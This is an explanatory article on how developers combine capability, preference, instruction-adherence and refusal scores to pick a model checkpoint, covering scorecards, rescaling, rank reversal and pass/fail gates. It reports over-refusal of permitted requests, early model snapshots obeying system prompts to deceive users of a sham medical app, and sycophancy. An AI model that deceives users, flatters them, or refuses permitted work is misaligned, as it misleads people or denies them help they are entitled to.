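# Decision rules for combining capability, preference and controllability scores when choosing a checkpoint

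## The choice and the scores that feed it

Checkpoint selection is the step in building a language model when the developer chooses which saved version of the model users will receive. Each saved version, called a checkpoint or sometimes a snapshot, is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from one point in a training run. Developers score each checkpoint on what it can do, how well people like its answers and how reliably it behaves as directed. The checkpoint that leads on one score often trails on another, so someone has to decide how to trade one against another. Common rules for that decision are weighted scorecards, pass/fail gates, ordered rules and selection from a Pareto frontier.

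### Where the candidates come from

A language model first learns to continue text from a large collection of documents (pretraining) and then learns to act as an assistant (post-training). Post-training runs in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns to favour the kind of answer that people or another model chose over an alternative. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for, for example, a mathematical answer that a program can verify. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) openly documented a recipe of this kind in *Tülu 3* and released a separate checkpoint after each stage.

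A single training stage can also produce many candidates. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes training runs that saved a checkpoint every 25 steps up to step 200, so each short run produced eight candidates. A developer who repeats such a run with five different mixtures of training data has forty. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a finished run leaves a sequence of checkpoints c₁, …, c_T, and a rule must choose one using limited test data. Each rule in that study follows a single signal, such as the probability that the model gives to held-out answers, and keeps the checkpoint with the best value. One signal always identifies a best checkpoint, apart from ties, but with four signals there may be no checkpoint that is best on all of them.

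Developers usually ship only one checkpoint. Each release needs its own round of testing, and Lambert reports in *Lecture 12* of his course on post-training that a thorough run of a modern test suite for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) can cost more than $100,000. Customers also build prompts and products around one model's habits, so a second model with different habits would need separate support. Even when a developer offers two products, both may use the same weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The developer can also keep the production model, the version that users have now, so candidates compete with it as well as with each other.

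### Capability and preference

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and a capability score is the share of those tasks that a checkpoint gets right. Terminal-Bench, a current benchmark, measures the share of hard, realistic command-line tasks that a model completes.

The resulting number depends on the test set-up as well as the weights. On tasks of this sort, a model runs inside a harness, a program that supplies prompts and tools and controls how much of the earlier work the model can see. Lambert notes that in one environment of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-made one. Longer time limits alone changed GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 6 to 15 points. Two checkpoints' scores are therefore comparable only if both were tested with the same set-up.

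A preference score measures how often judges choose a checkpoint's answer over another model's answer to the same request. The judges may be people, or a second language model that works from a written marking guide. The usual form is the win rate:

win rate of X against Y = (number of requests on which the judge prefers X's answer) ÷ (number of requests)

A win rate of 50 per cent means parity. Model judges are cheap, but they have known biases. *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* (Xu, Li and Salas, 2026) lists biases towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and the judge model's own output.

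Their own test used win rates to choose between checkpoints of a model that reads both images and text, on about 2,400 requests. When the judge model scored each answer separately, the checkpoint labelled 2k beat the one labelled 12k in 57% of comparisons. When the judge ranked the answers side by side, the figure was 69%, so changing only the judging method raised the win rate by twelve points. The labels appear to count training steps. If they do, the judge preferred the earliest of the three checkpoints in that comparison, and the last save of a run is not a safe default.

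Lambert reports that developers still use human comparisons to assess what benchmarks cannot measure. But win rates don't capture everything either. For example, an answer can win a comparison despite breaking a word limit if the judge doesn't count the words.

### Instruction adherence and steerability

A controllability score measures how reliably a model behaves as directed. One such score is instruction adherence, the share of explicit instructions and limits that the model follows. The most objective tests use instructions that a program can check, such as a maximum length, a required file format or a forbidden word. IFEval, as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it, has about 540 prompts and 25 types of constraint, while the newer and harder IFBench has 58 types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced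 IFBench, found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and generalized poorly to others. A high IFEval score may therefore partly reflect how closely the training data resembled IFEval.

A developer can count constraints one by one, or can pass a prompt only if the model respected every constraint in it. The difference matters when prompts contain several constraints. If a checkpoint respects 88% of single constraints and its errors are independent, it will get a prompt with three constraints entirely right about 68% of the time. A checkpoint that respects 80% of single constraints will do so about 51% of the time, so the gap between the two grows from eight points to about seventeen.

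A simple program can't check some limits. *VerIF* (2025) found that code was more accurate than a model judge at checking length, format and keywords, but less accurate for style and content. Many limits that real users set have no easily verified answer, which *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* acknowledges as a gap in its own test.

Steerability is the broader property of how much a model's behaviour changes when someone sets its tone, gives it a persona or writes a system prompt (the standing instructions that apply before the user types anything). Tone is among the easier settings to test. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tested tone and topic because they were the least subjective constraints on meaning, and left out clarity and fluency because readers disagree about them.

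A developer can measure the effect of a system prompt by running the same test with and without it. Anthropic did so when it measured how often its models acknowledge opposing political views. Without a system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in 41.4% of cases and its predecessor, Sonnet 5, in 45.7%. On the claude.ai website, where the system prompt directs the model to engage even-handedly across viewpoints, the rates were 60.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 52.9% for Sonnet 5. The newer model's rate rose by almost 19 points and the older one's by about 7. The comparison is rough because the system prompts may have differed between the two releases, but it shows that a model that scores lower than another without a system prompt can score higher with one.

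### Two ways to get a refusal wrong

Refusal correctness, the other main controllability score, is the share of requests that a model handles rightly, by refusing harmful ones and answering harmless ones. A model can therefore fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which developers call over-refusal. Let *w* be the share of harmful requests in the test, *h* the share of those that the model refuses, and *b* the share of harmless requests that it answers. Then

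refusal correctness = *w* · *h* + (1 − *w*) · *b*

and the total can stand still while *h* and *b* move in opposite directions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 contains a clear example. Anthropic tested several models as coding agents on 61 security-related requests that break its usage policy and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, running each request ten times. The averages in the last column are calculated from the card's figures.

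| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Permitted requests helped (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60 | 97.33 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37 | 91.55 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24 | 94.84 | 95.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25 | 99.64 | 94.9 |

The average score rises by five points from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but that combines a rise of nearly 16 points in refusals of harmful requests with a fall of nearly 6 points in help with permitted ones. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 have averages a tenth of a point apart, yet Mythos 5 failed to refuse about twice as many harmful requests, while Opus 4.8 failed to help with about fourteen times as many permitted ones. A security firm and a child-safety officer would be unlikely to consider the two models equal.

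The near-tie also depends on the test having equal numbers of harmful and benign requests. If one request in ten were harmful, the same behaviour would give Opus 4.8 a score of 94.9 and Mythos 5 a score of 98.7. By choosing the mix of requests, whoever composes the test decides how many over-refusals count as much as one harmful answer, perhaps without noticing.

Reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other. Anthropic reports that, on the same kind of test, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, compared with 66.6% and 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. If a developer's candidates improve on one error only by getting worse on the other, that tradeoff is specific to those candidates, and more training may remove it.

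System prompts matter here as much as they do for steerability. On a wider set of harmful requests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 without a system prompt gave a harmless response 96.65% of the time, about a point less than Sonnet 4.6. With the claude.ai system prompt, Sonnet 5's rate rose to 99.20%, about a point more than Sonnet 4.6's. Its over-refusal rate also rose, from 0.59% to 1.54%. A developer who compares checkpoints without the system prompt used in deployment may rank them in the wrong order.

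### When more deference is worse

A crude measure of responsiveness to system prompts gives a model credit for following harmful ones, so a higher controllability score is not always better. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes early snapshots that followed harmful system prompts far too readily. One group of tests set the model up to deceive its users, for example as the engine of a medical-advice app that sold sham products. The early snapshots complied in almost every case, and the final model returned to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, although it did not think this was the sole cause.

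Milder cases are harder to classify. On a small number of prompts about violent extremism, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 more willing than Sonnet 4.6 to write persuasive text in a requested persona's voice. Sonnet 4.6 tended to explain the topic analytically instead. The change counts as an improvement in steerability but also as a decline in refusal behaviour.

Maximising instruction adherence makes sense only for instructions the model ought to follow. A developer therefore also needs to measure refusal correctness to see whether a checkpoint has become more reliable or merely more compliant. Program-checked instruction tests will not reveal the difference, because they use harmless instructions such as word counts. Refusal tests will reveal it only if they include harmful system prompts.

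### Should B's gains buy its losses?

In an invented example, a developer has four candidate checkpoints, A to D, and a production model. All scores are percentages. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons won against the production model, so the production model's own win rate is 50.

| | Capability | Win rate | Instruction adherence | Refusal correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 88 | 90 |
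| B | 78 | 58 | 80 | 84 |
| C | 73 | 53 | 83 | 86 |
| D | 77 | 57 | 79 | 83 |
| Production model | 69 | 50 | 85 | 88 |

Checkpoint A is a cautious release, and users would notice little beyond slightly better behaviour. B would attract the most attention. It scores nine points higher than the production model on capability and wins 58% of comparisons, but it scores five points lower on instruction adherence and four points lower on refusal correctness. C has a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. D scores one point below B on every measure.

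B's losses look larger when counted as failures. The production model ignores 150 of 1,000 explicit instructions and B ignores 200. In the refusal test, the production model mishandles 120 of 1,000 requests and B mishandles 160, so both kinds of failure rise by a third. But B fails only 220 of 1,000 benchmark tasks, compared with 310 for the production model. A student who wants help with hard mathematics would probably choose B, while a company whose software breaks when an answer is in the wrong format probably would not, and the developer has to serve both with one model.

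Decision rules differ first in whether a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. A compensatory rule allows this, so enough capability can offset any loss of adherence. A non-compensatory rule does not allow it for at least some losses. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), on models that control robots, uses a non-compensatory rule. A checkpoint qualifies only if the robot succeeds at most 10% of the time at the tasks it should no longer perform, and if its success at the tasks it should keep has fallen by at most ten percentage points. The rule then selects the qualifying checkpoint with the highest success at the retained tasks. As long as some checkpoint qualifies, one with 11% success at the unwanted tasks is rejected, however well it does everything else.

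A non-compensatory rule can still use a compensatory score. If a developer requires at least 88 in refusal correctness, high capability cannot make up for a lower score. But refusal correctness averages performance on two kinds of refusal error, so doing well on one can still offset doing badly on the other, as happens in the nearly equal averages of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The developer can prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each.

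## Weighted scorecards: one score can offset another

A weighted scorecard is the simplest compensatory rule. The developer multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and picks the checkpoint with the highest total:

total = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are a checkpoint's scores, and the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are positive numbers that add up to 1. The arithmetic mean is a scorecard with equal weights. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies voting theory to benchmarks, describes it as the prevailing way to turn scores on many tasks into one ranking.

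### The exchange rate

If a checkpoint loses one point on score *j*, its total falls by *w*ⱼ. A gain of *g* points on score *i* raises the total by *g* · *w*ᵢ. The two changes cancel when

*g* = *w*ⱼ ÷ *w*ᵢ

so the ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between the two scores. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, a study of the indices that rank countries and universities, read weights in the same way. For them the ratio gives the rise in one variable that offsets a unit fall in another.

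The table below applies two sets of weights to the invented example. The weights are in the order capability, win rate, instruction adherence and refusal correctness.

| | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| B | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| C | 73.75 | 75.9 |
| D | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| Production model | 73.0 | 75.7 |

With equal weights, a point on any score offsets a point on any other. B scores eight points lower than A on instruction adherence and six points lower on refusal correctness, but 16 points higher on the other two scores combined, so it wins by half a point. With the second set of weights, each point of controllability offsets 1.5 points of capability or preference. B would now need a 21-point lead on the other two scores to offset its 14-point deficit in controllability. Its lead is only 16 points, so A wins.

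The crossover is easy to find. Let *s* be the combined weight of capability and preference, split equally between them, and split the rest equally between the two controllability scores. B leads A by an average of 8 points on the first pair and trails by an average of 7 on the second, so

B's total − A's total = 8*s* − 7(1 − *s*) = 15*s* − 7

which is positive once *s* exceeds 7/15, or about 46.7%. A developer who gives capability and preference 46% of the weight ships A, and one who gives them 47% ships B. It's hard to imagine an argument for one of those figures that would not serve equally well for the other.

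The result depends heavily on whether A is a candidate. If the developer had never trained A, B would replace the production model as soon as *s* exceeded about 35%, even with almost two thirds of the weight on controllability.

The exchange rate also stays the same however far a score has fallen. Suppose a fifth checkpoint scored 95 on capability and 70 on win rate, but only 65 on instruction adherence and 71 on refusal correctness. With equal weights, its total would be 75.25 and it would beat B, even though it would fail to follow 350 of every 1,000 instructions. Paruolo and colleagues report this as the standard criticism of linear indices, and it applies to any choice of positive weights.

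### Weights that nobody chose

A developer can set an exchange rate without meaning to. Suppose a test suite contains nine capability benchmarks and one measure of refusal correctness, and the developer takes a plain average of the ten. A one-point rise on each of the nine then offsets a nine-point fall in refusal correctness. If B's eight-point lead over A held on all nine benchmarks, its six-point deficit in refusal correctness would lower its average by only 0.6 points, and that average would still be 6.6 points higher than A's. Tülu 3's average also combines many capability benchmarks with a single safety score.

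Near-duplicate benchmarks make this worse because each copy is weighted separately. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task reverses the ranking, so that the agent that was last now leads with 88 and the former leader comes last with 84.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found the same weakness in a real ranking. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2 averaged six benchmarks, and the study covered 4,576 models. Two of the benchmarks, the reasoning test BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically (rank correlation 0.96), so the average counted much the same ability twice. Without MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place. IFEval, which tests instruction adherence, overlapped least with the other benchmarks but had one sixth of the weight, while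 the other five, which overlapped a good deal, shared the rest.

A score that varies widely between candidates can also decide the ranking, while one on which they are nearly equal can hardly affect it. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates her staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the three scores are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total. The dean can remove this effect by standardising the scores to equal variance, but correlation can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each shares about 66% of its variance with the total, and publications only 23%.

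Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, correct the intended weights by multiplying them by the inverse of the scores' correlation matrix. This makes each score's correlation with the total proportional to its intended weight. In the dean's second case, the corrected weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.59 : 0.59, with publications weighted most. The method needs many more candidates than a checkpoint decision usually has. With four candidates and four scores, for example, the correlation matrix has no inverse.

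It isn't clear that a developer should want equal influence anyway. If all the candidates refuse equally well, refusal correctness ought to have little effect on the choice. But near the top of a scale, a small spread can hide a large difference in failures. A checkpoint that refuses 99.0% of harmful requests answers ten times as many of them as one that refuses 99.9%. With equal weights, one extra point of capability more than offsets that 0.9-point gap.

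### How an unwanted candidate changes the winner

Developers who want to even out the spreads often rescale the scores before they add them. In min-max rescaling, which Paruolo and colleagues call the most common approach, the worst candidate on each score gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest in the pool) ÷ (highest in the pool − lowest in the pool)

The totals below use weights of 0.24, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.26, first with all four candidates in the pool and then without D.

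| | D in the pool | D removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| B | 0.546 | 0.480 |
| C | 0.407 | 0.364 |
| D | 0.420 | – |

Including D in the pool changes whether A or B wins, even though nobody would choose D, because B beats it on every score. D has the lowest instruction adherence and refusal correctness. B is one point higher on each, which adds 0.066 to its total. Removing D makes B the lowest on both, so B loses that 0.066. A's total stays the same because A was already at 0 or 1 on every score.

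This happens because rescaling makes the trade-off between scores depend on which candidates are in the pool. After rescaling, one point on a score is worth that score's weight divided by its range among the candidates. Removing D narrows the range of refusal correctness from seven points to six, so one point of refusal correctness offsets 1.44 points of capability instead of 1.24, even though the weights in the developer's document do not change.

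Decision theorists call this rank reversal. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace its study to Belton and Gear, who demonstrated it in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a method that derives weights from pairwise comparisons. Saaty, who devised AHP, and Vargas replied that reversal is not necessarily a fault, because a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. Dyer objected that the preference between two options should not depend on an irrelevant third option.

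Dyer's argument is stronger here. A new checkpoint could change the context if it showed, for example, that high capability and high adherence were possible together. D provides no such evidence, since B already does better on every score.

Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, used a constructed problem with eight suppliers and five criteria to test how often adding or removing an option reverses the order of others. He used min-max rescaling and his own new scoring rule rather than a plain weighted sum. Adding one supplier that was worse than all the others on every criterion reversed the order of three pairs. Removing each original supplier in turn caused reversals in three of the eight cases. One constructed problem cannot show how common reversals are among checkpoints. Edalatpanah also proved that, under his rule, these reversals disappear if the lowest and highest values used for rescaling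 are fixed in advance. The same holds for a weighted sum, because each checkpoint's total then depends only on its own scores.

Pools of checkpoints are particularly prone to this problem because their membership often depends on when checkpoints happened to be saved. If the developer includes one checkpoint from early in training with a capability score of 54, the range of capability scores grows from 8 points to 24, and each point counts for a third of what it did before.

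Replacing scores with ranks still leaves the result dependent on which candidates are in the pool. *Encoder vs Decoder* (2024) sets out criteria for a multilingual leaderboard, including that adding a model should barely change the combined scores of the others, and finds that average ranks only partly meet this criterion. In the example, B has the best average rank when D is in the pool (2.0, against 2.5 for A and C), but all three tie at 2.0 when D is removed.

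### Measuring from the production model

The production model is a baseline that does not depend on the other candidates. A developer can measure change from it in at least three ways: in points, as a percentage change in the score, or as a percentage change in failures. With equal weights, the average changes for A and B are as follows.

| Average change from the production model | A | B |
|---|---|---|
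| Points | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Percentage change in scores | +1.8 | +4.7 |
| Percentage change in failures (lower is better) | −10.0 | +5.4 |

Subtracting the production model's scores doesn't change the ranking, because every candidate's total drops by the same amount. It makes the results easier to read, because zero means no overall change and B's losses of five and four points appear as negative numbers.

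Dividing by the production model's scores does change how much of one score offsets a point of another. The production model has a win rate of 50 and a refusal correctness of 88, so a point of win rate counts as 2% and a point of refusal correctness as about 1.1%. This favours B. With weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, A is ahead by one point on raw scores, but after the division B wins by 2.7% to 2.0%.

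Counting failures has the opposite effect, because B's instruction and refusal failures each rise by a third while its failed benchmark tasks fall by only 29%. With equal weights, A wins on this measure and B scores worse than the production model. When scores are already high, failure counts probably better reflect what users notice, since someone who relies on a limit remembers the times the model broke it. They suit win rates less well, because losing half of the comparisons with the production model means only that the two models are equally preferred.

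None of the three allows rank reversal within one round of selection. They can still shift between rounds, because each release replaces the production model. With percentages, this also changes the exchange rates between scores for the next round.

### Averages that punish a weak score

Other ways of combining scores limit how much high scores can offset a low one. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product, and a low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. The maximin rule picks the checkpoint whose lowest score is highest.

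| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.5 | 72.6 | 50 |
| B | 75.0 | 74.3 | 58 |
| C | 73.75 | 72.5 | 53 |
| D | 74.0 | 73.2 | 57 |

Both rules still pick B, and the geometric mean increases B's lead over A from 0.5 to 1.7. The win rate is the lowest score in every row, and A's is the lowest of all. Both rules penalize A's win rate of 50 as a serious weakness, although it means only that judges like A as much as the production model. Neither rule distinguishes it from an instruction adherence of 50, which would be a disaster.

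With unequal weights, using a geometric mean can even reverse a choice that favoured controllability. At weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, A leads by a point on the arithmetic total, but B leads on the weighted geometric mean, by 75.7 to 75.6. The effect of an extra point on a geometric mean is proportional to the score's weight divided by the score. At equal weights, an extra point of win rate at 50 therefore raises the mean about 1.8 times as much as an extra point of refusal correctness at 90.

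Min-max rescaling before multiplication creates another problem, because the worst candidate on each score gets a zero, which makes its whole product zero. In Edalatpanah's supplier problem, this left five of the eight options tied at zero. In the checkpoint example, A and D both drop to zero and C wins, with a geometric mean of 0.40 to B's 0.35. Maximin also chooses C on rescaled scores. C is not the worst on any score, but it has lower instruction adherence and refusal correctness than the production model.

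Maximin works better when applied to changes from the production model's scores. The worst change is 0 for A, −2 for C, −5 for B and −6 for D, so A comes first among the candidates. The production model also has a worst change of 0, so the developer has to break the tie in A's favor because A is better on three scores and equal on the fourth. The rule protects controllability here only because the controllability scores are the ones that fell. A checkpoint that raised instruction adherence by ten points and lost one point of win rate would rank below the production model.

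Some benchmark builders prefer the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak scores more than the geometric mean does. In an example from *ATLAS* (2026), scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper prints 50.6, apparently by mistake). *PRISM-VLM* (2026) shows that under a harmonic mean the effective weight of a score is inversely proportional to the square of its value, so each model's weakest areas get most of the weight.

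In both benchmarks, the choice of average hardly changed the overall ranking. *ATLAS* compared 26 models on tests with long inputs, and its arithmetic and geometric rankings had correlations of at least 0.995 with the harmonic one. The lowest-score rule differed most, with a correlation of 0.945 in one setting. *PRISM-VLM* reports correlations of 0.94 or more for its own variants. But these figures describe whole tables of models, many of which are better or worse than others on every score. A high correlation does not show whether first place changes, which is all a developer with a few close candidates needs to know. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the new ranking of 4,576 models agreed closely with the old one, but the leader changed.

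### Where do the weights come from?

Every version of the rule so far needs weights, and Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, notes that even domain experts struggle to state theirs precisely. He applied three sets of weights to eight language models' scores for qualities such as toxicity, robustness and privacy. With extra weight on robustness, GPT-4 came first with 71.9, while GPT-3.5 scored 71.8 and Llama 2 scored 69.7. With extra weight on toxicity, Llama 2 won by a wide margin, scoring 75.8 to GPT-4's 63.6.

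Deriving weights from simpler judgements can introduce its own arbitrary choices. Mazurek and Calvo describe a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared space station features in pairs and marked the more important one in each. In NASA's manual, each "more important" judgement counted as 2 when priorities were calculated. Mazurek and Calvo reworked the figures for six of the features and found that using 6 instead of 2 swapped the third and fourth places, although the astronauts' answers were the same. The swap occurred with the usual AHP calculation but not with one based on geometric means.

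Steinle's answer is to draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each model wins. In the invented example, if every set of weights is equally likely, B wins about 55% of the time and A about 45%. D never wins, because B beats it on every score. C never wins either, although no other checkpoint dominates it. Pareto-frontier selection is one way to keep a checkpoint like C under consideration. From the 55 to 45 split, a developer can at least see that the scores do not clearly favour one checkpoint and that the decision depends on the weights.

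Sha and Zhao ran a similar test on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, the leader differed from the equal-weight leader 38% of the time, and 23 models ranked first at least once. With weights close to equal, the leader still differed 12% of the time. The equal-weight leader ranked only 441st in mathematics.

No choice of weights removes a real conflict between two scores. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, no positively weighted sum of them can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2) with both. Among 188 well-known models, they found a correlation of −0.27 between IFEval and the science benchmark GPQA, which gives a limit of 0.60. The correlation was positive across all 4,576 models, so the conflict was specific to the smaller group. Conflicts can be much stronger in a small set of candidates that trade one quality for another.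 In the invented example, capability and instruction adherence have a correlation of −0.96 across the four checkpoints. This gives a limit of about 0.14, so a total made from those two scores would reveal very little about at least one of them.

### A scorecard in use

Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, published a scorecard for choosing between language models, together with the decision it produced. Their candidates were finished models at different reasoning settings rather than checkpoints, but the rule would work in the same way for either. It chooses the candidate with the highest composite score:

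composite = Σ (weight × rescaled quality) − (weight × rescaled cost) − (weight × rescaled response time)

The rule uses min-max rescaling across the candidates, so it is open to the rank reversal that D causes in the example.

They used it at Redo.io, a non-profit platform that helps lawyers bring claims under California's Racial Justice Act. The language model wrote reports explaining statistics that ordinary software had already calculated. A judge model scored the reports on nine aspects of quality. Comparison between statistical methods had been the weakest aspect in the previous round, so the team gave it a weight of 5 and everything else, including cost and response time, a weight of 1.

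Of the 11 candidates, three settings of Anthropic's Opus model had the same average quality score, 0.92, but their composite scores were 10.92, 11.60 and 11.94. The lowest- and highest-scoring of the three both cost about 8 cents per report, and their response times differed by only two seconds, so the gap of about one point between them must come almost entirely from quality, where the plain average shows no difference. The fivefold weight and the rescaling probably both contributed. Rescaling stretches the distance between the best and worst candidate to the full scale, even when that distance is small.

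Each round of the process ends with a card that records the weights, the reasons for them, and every candidate's scores. Komarla and Szymanski argue that this makes priorities "explicit and auditable", which is the best argument for scorecards in general. Someone who thinks a weight of 5 is too high can try another and see whether the choice changes. A team that discusses candidates without a formula also trades one score against another, but nobody can check the rates it uses. A scorecard also gives an answer unless there is an exact tie, and with positive weights it never picks a dominated checkpoint.

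An audit is of limited use if the team adjusts the weights after seeing the scores. In the invented example, someone who favours B needs only to raise a weight from 46% to 47%, and the priorities will still look reasonable. Setting the weights before any results arrive would help. Komarla and Szymanski ask teams to do this with minimum release scores, so that nobody can choose a minimum to fit the result, though they admit that they had not set such minimums themselves. The chosen model later averaged 0.92 with the judge on a larger set of reports, but scored only 0.74 on comparing statistical methods and 0.75 on stating the limits of the data, and the team decided not to release it.

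Their framework also lets a team replace a score's weight with a fixed limit. Instead of subtracting a weighted cost, the team can set a budget and choose the candidate with the highest weighted quality within it. Higher quality then can't make up for going over budget, and a candidate gets no credit for coming in under it. Komarla and Szymanski offer this option for cost and response time, but the same algebra works for any score. A developer could set a minimum for refusal correctness and use the weights only to choose among the checkpoints that meet it.

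## Pass/fail gates and ordered rules: losses that gains cannot buy back

A rule with gates works in two steps. The developer discards every checkpoint that misses a minimum on some score, whatever its other scores, and then picks the remaining checkpoint that scores highest on another measure, such as capability. The extreme checkpoint that won on equal weights despite an instruction adherence of 65 would probably be discarded in the first step.

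In the invented example, if the developer requires at least 82 on instruction adherence and 85 on refusal correctness, A and C pass, while B and D miss both minimums. The developer then chooses C because its capability score is 73, compared with A's 70. If the developer lowers the minimums to 80 and 84, B exactly meets both and is chosen for its capability score of 78.

No weighted scorecard could have chosen C. The averages of A's and B's scores (74, 54, 84 and 87) are higher than C's scores (73, 53, 83 and 86) on all four measures. Whatever the weights, the average of A's and B's totals is therefore higher than C's total, so at least one of A and B beats C. C wins under the gates because they remove B, and the second step then does not count A's lead in controllability.

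### Above and below the minimum

With the minimums at 82 and 85, B would fail even with a perfect capability score. Among the checkpoints that pass, the one with the highest capability score wins, however small its lead. C beats A because it scores three points higher on capability, even though it scores five points lower on instruction adherence and four points lower on refusal correctness. It would still have won with a capability score of 70.1.

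When candidates trade controllability for capability, the most capable one that passes usually passes narrowly. C exceeds each of the higher minimums by one point, and B exactly meets the lower ones. A developer who picks 82 as the worst tolerable result should therefore expect to ship a checkpoint that scores close to 82.

The developer can soften this by using the equal-weight scorecard as the second step. A then beats C by 74.5 to 73.75. The gates still rule out large losses, and the scorecard counts smaller losses against a checkpoint.

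A strict pass/fail cutoff is hard to defend if taken literally. On a test with 1,000 instructions, checkpoints that score 82.0% and 81.9% differ by only one instruction, and that difference can be due to chance. A strict cutoff makes most sense when something outside the developer's control imposes it, such as a contract that requires a certain level of reliability.

A gate can also rule out a broken checkpoint whose faults improve its score. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained many versions of three open Qwen models, varying the strength of a technique meant to limit sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). At high strengths, some models began to give repetitive or unclear answers, which do not count as sycophantic. Selecting only for the lowest sycophancy rate could have picked one of these models. The researchers therefore excluded any checkpoint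 that gave repetitive or unclear answers to more than 4.5% of 400 prompts, then chose the one with the lowest sycophancy rate from the rest.

That gate did not protect scores outside the selection rule, and Wang and colleagues' rule left out refusal of harmful requests. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the chosen checkpoint was much less sycophantic than a version trained without the technique, but it refused slightly fewer harmful requests.

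### Fixed and relative gates

The minimums of 82 and 85 are fixed gates, so they stay the same between releases. A relative gate depends on the production model's score and might reject a candidate that scores more than one point lower. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, supports both. A developer can set a lower limit, an upper limit or both on a score, and can limit its change from a baseline model's score, measured as a difference or a ratio. The developer can also require a candidate to pass every check.

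The table shows which checkpoints pass under different gates and which of them has the highest capability score.

| Minimums (instruction adherence, refusal correctness) | Candidates that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 82 and 85 | A, C | C |
| Fixed at 80 and 84 | A, B, C | B |
| At most 1 point below production (84 and 87) | A | A |
| At most 2 points below production (83 and 86) | A, C | C |
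| At most 5 points below production (80 and 83) | A, B, C | B |

Only A passes with a one-point margin, and each of the other two possible winners wins at some wider margin. The fixed minimums of 82 and 85 happen to equal a three-point margin in this round, so both kinds of gate would choose the same candidate now but might choose differently after the next release.

A relative gate is better at preventing sudden losses, while a fixed gate is better at enforcing a standard. If the production model followed only 60% of instructions, a relative gate with a one-point margin would accept a candidate that followed 59%. A fixed minimum of 82% would reject that candidate, but it would also reject one that followed 75%, leaving users with the 60% model.

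A relative gate also needs a baseline. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a set-up in which the software does not apply limits on change during the first run, because there is no earlier model to compare with. A first release therefore has only its fixed gates. The component also checks every score on each slice of the test data that the developer has defined. For example, a developer could set a minimum for each language so that good results in English do not offset poor ones in Thai.

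### Baseline drift

A relative gate moves whenever the developer ships a new model, so small permitted losses can add up. Suppose the margin is two points and C ships with 83 on instruction adherence and 86 on refusal correctness. The next round's minimums are 81 and 84. If the winner of that round scores exactly those minimums, the minimums for the following round are 79 and 82. B and D would both pass then, although the developer rejected them in the first round for falling too far.

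If the third release also uses the whole margin, instruction adherence will have fallen from 85 to 79, even though every release followed the rule. The model will fail to follow 210 of every 1,000 instructions instead of 150, an increase of 40%. In general, a score can fall by *n* × *m* points over *n* releases if each has a margin of *m* points.

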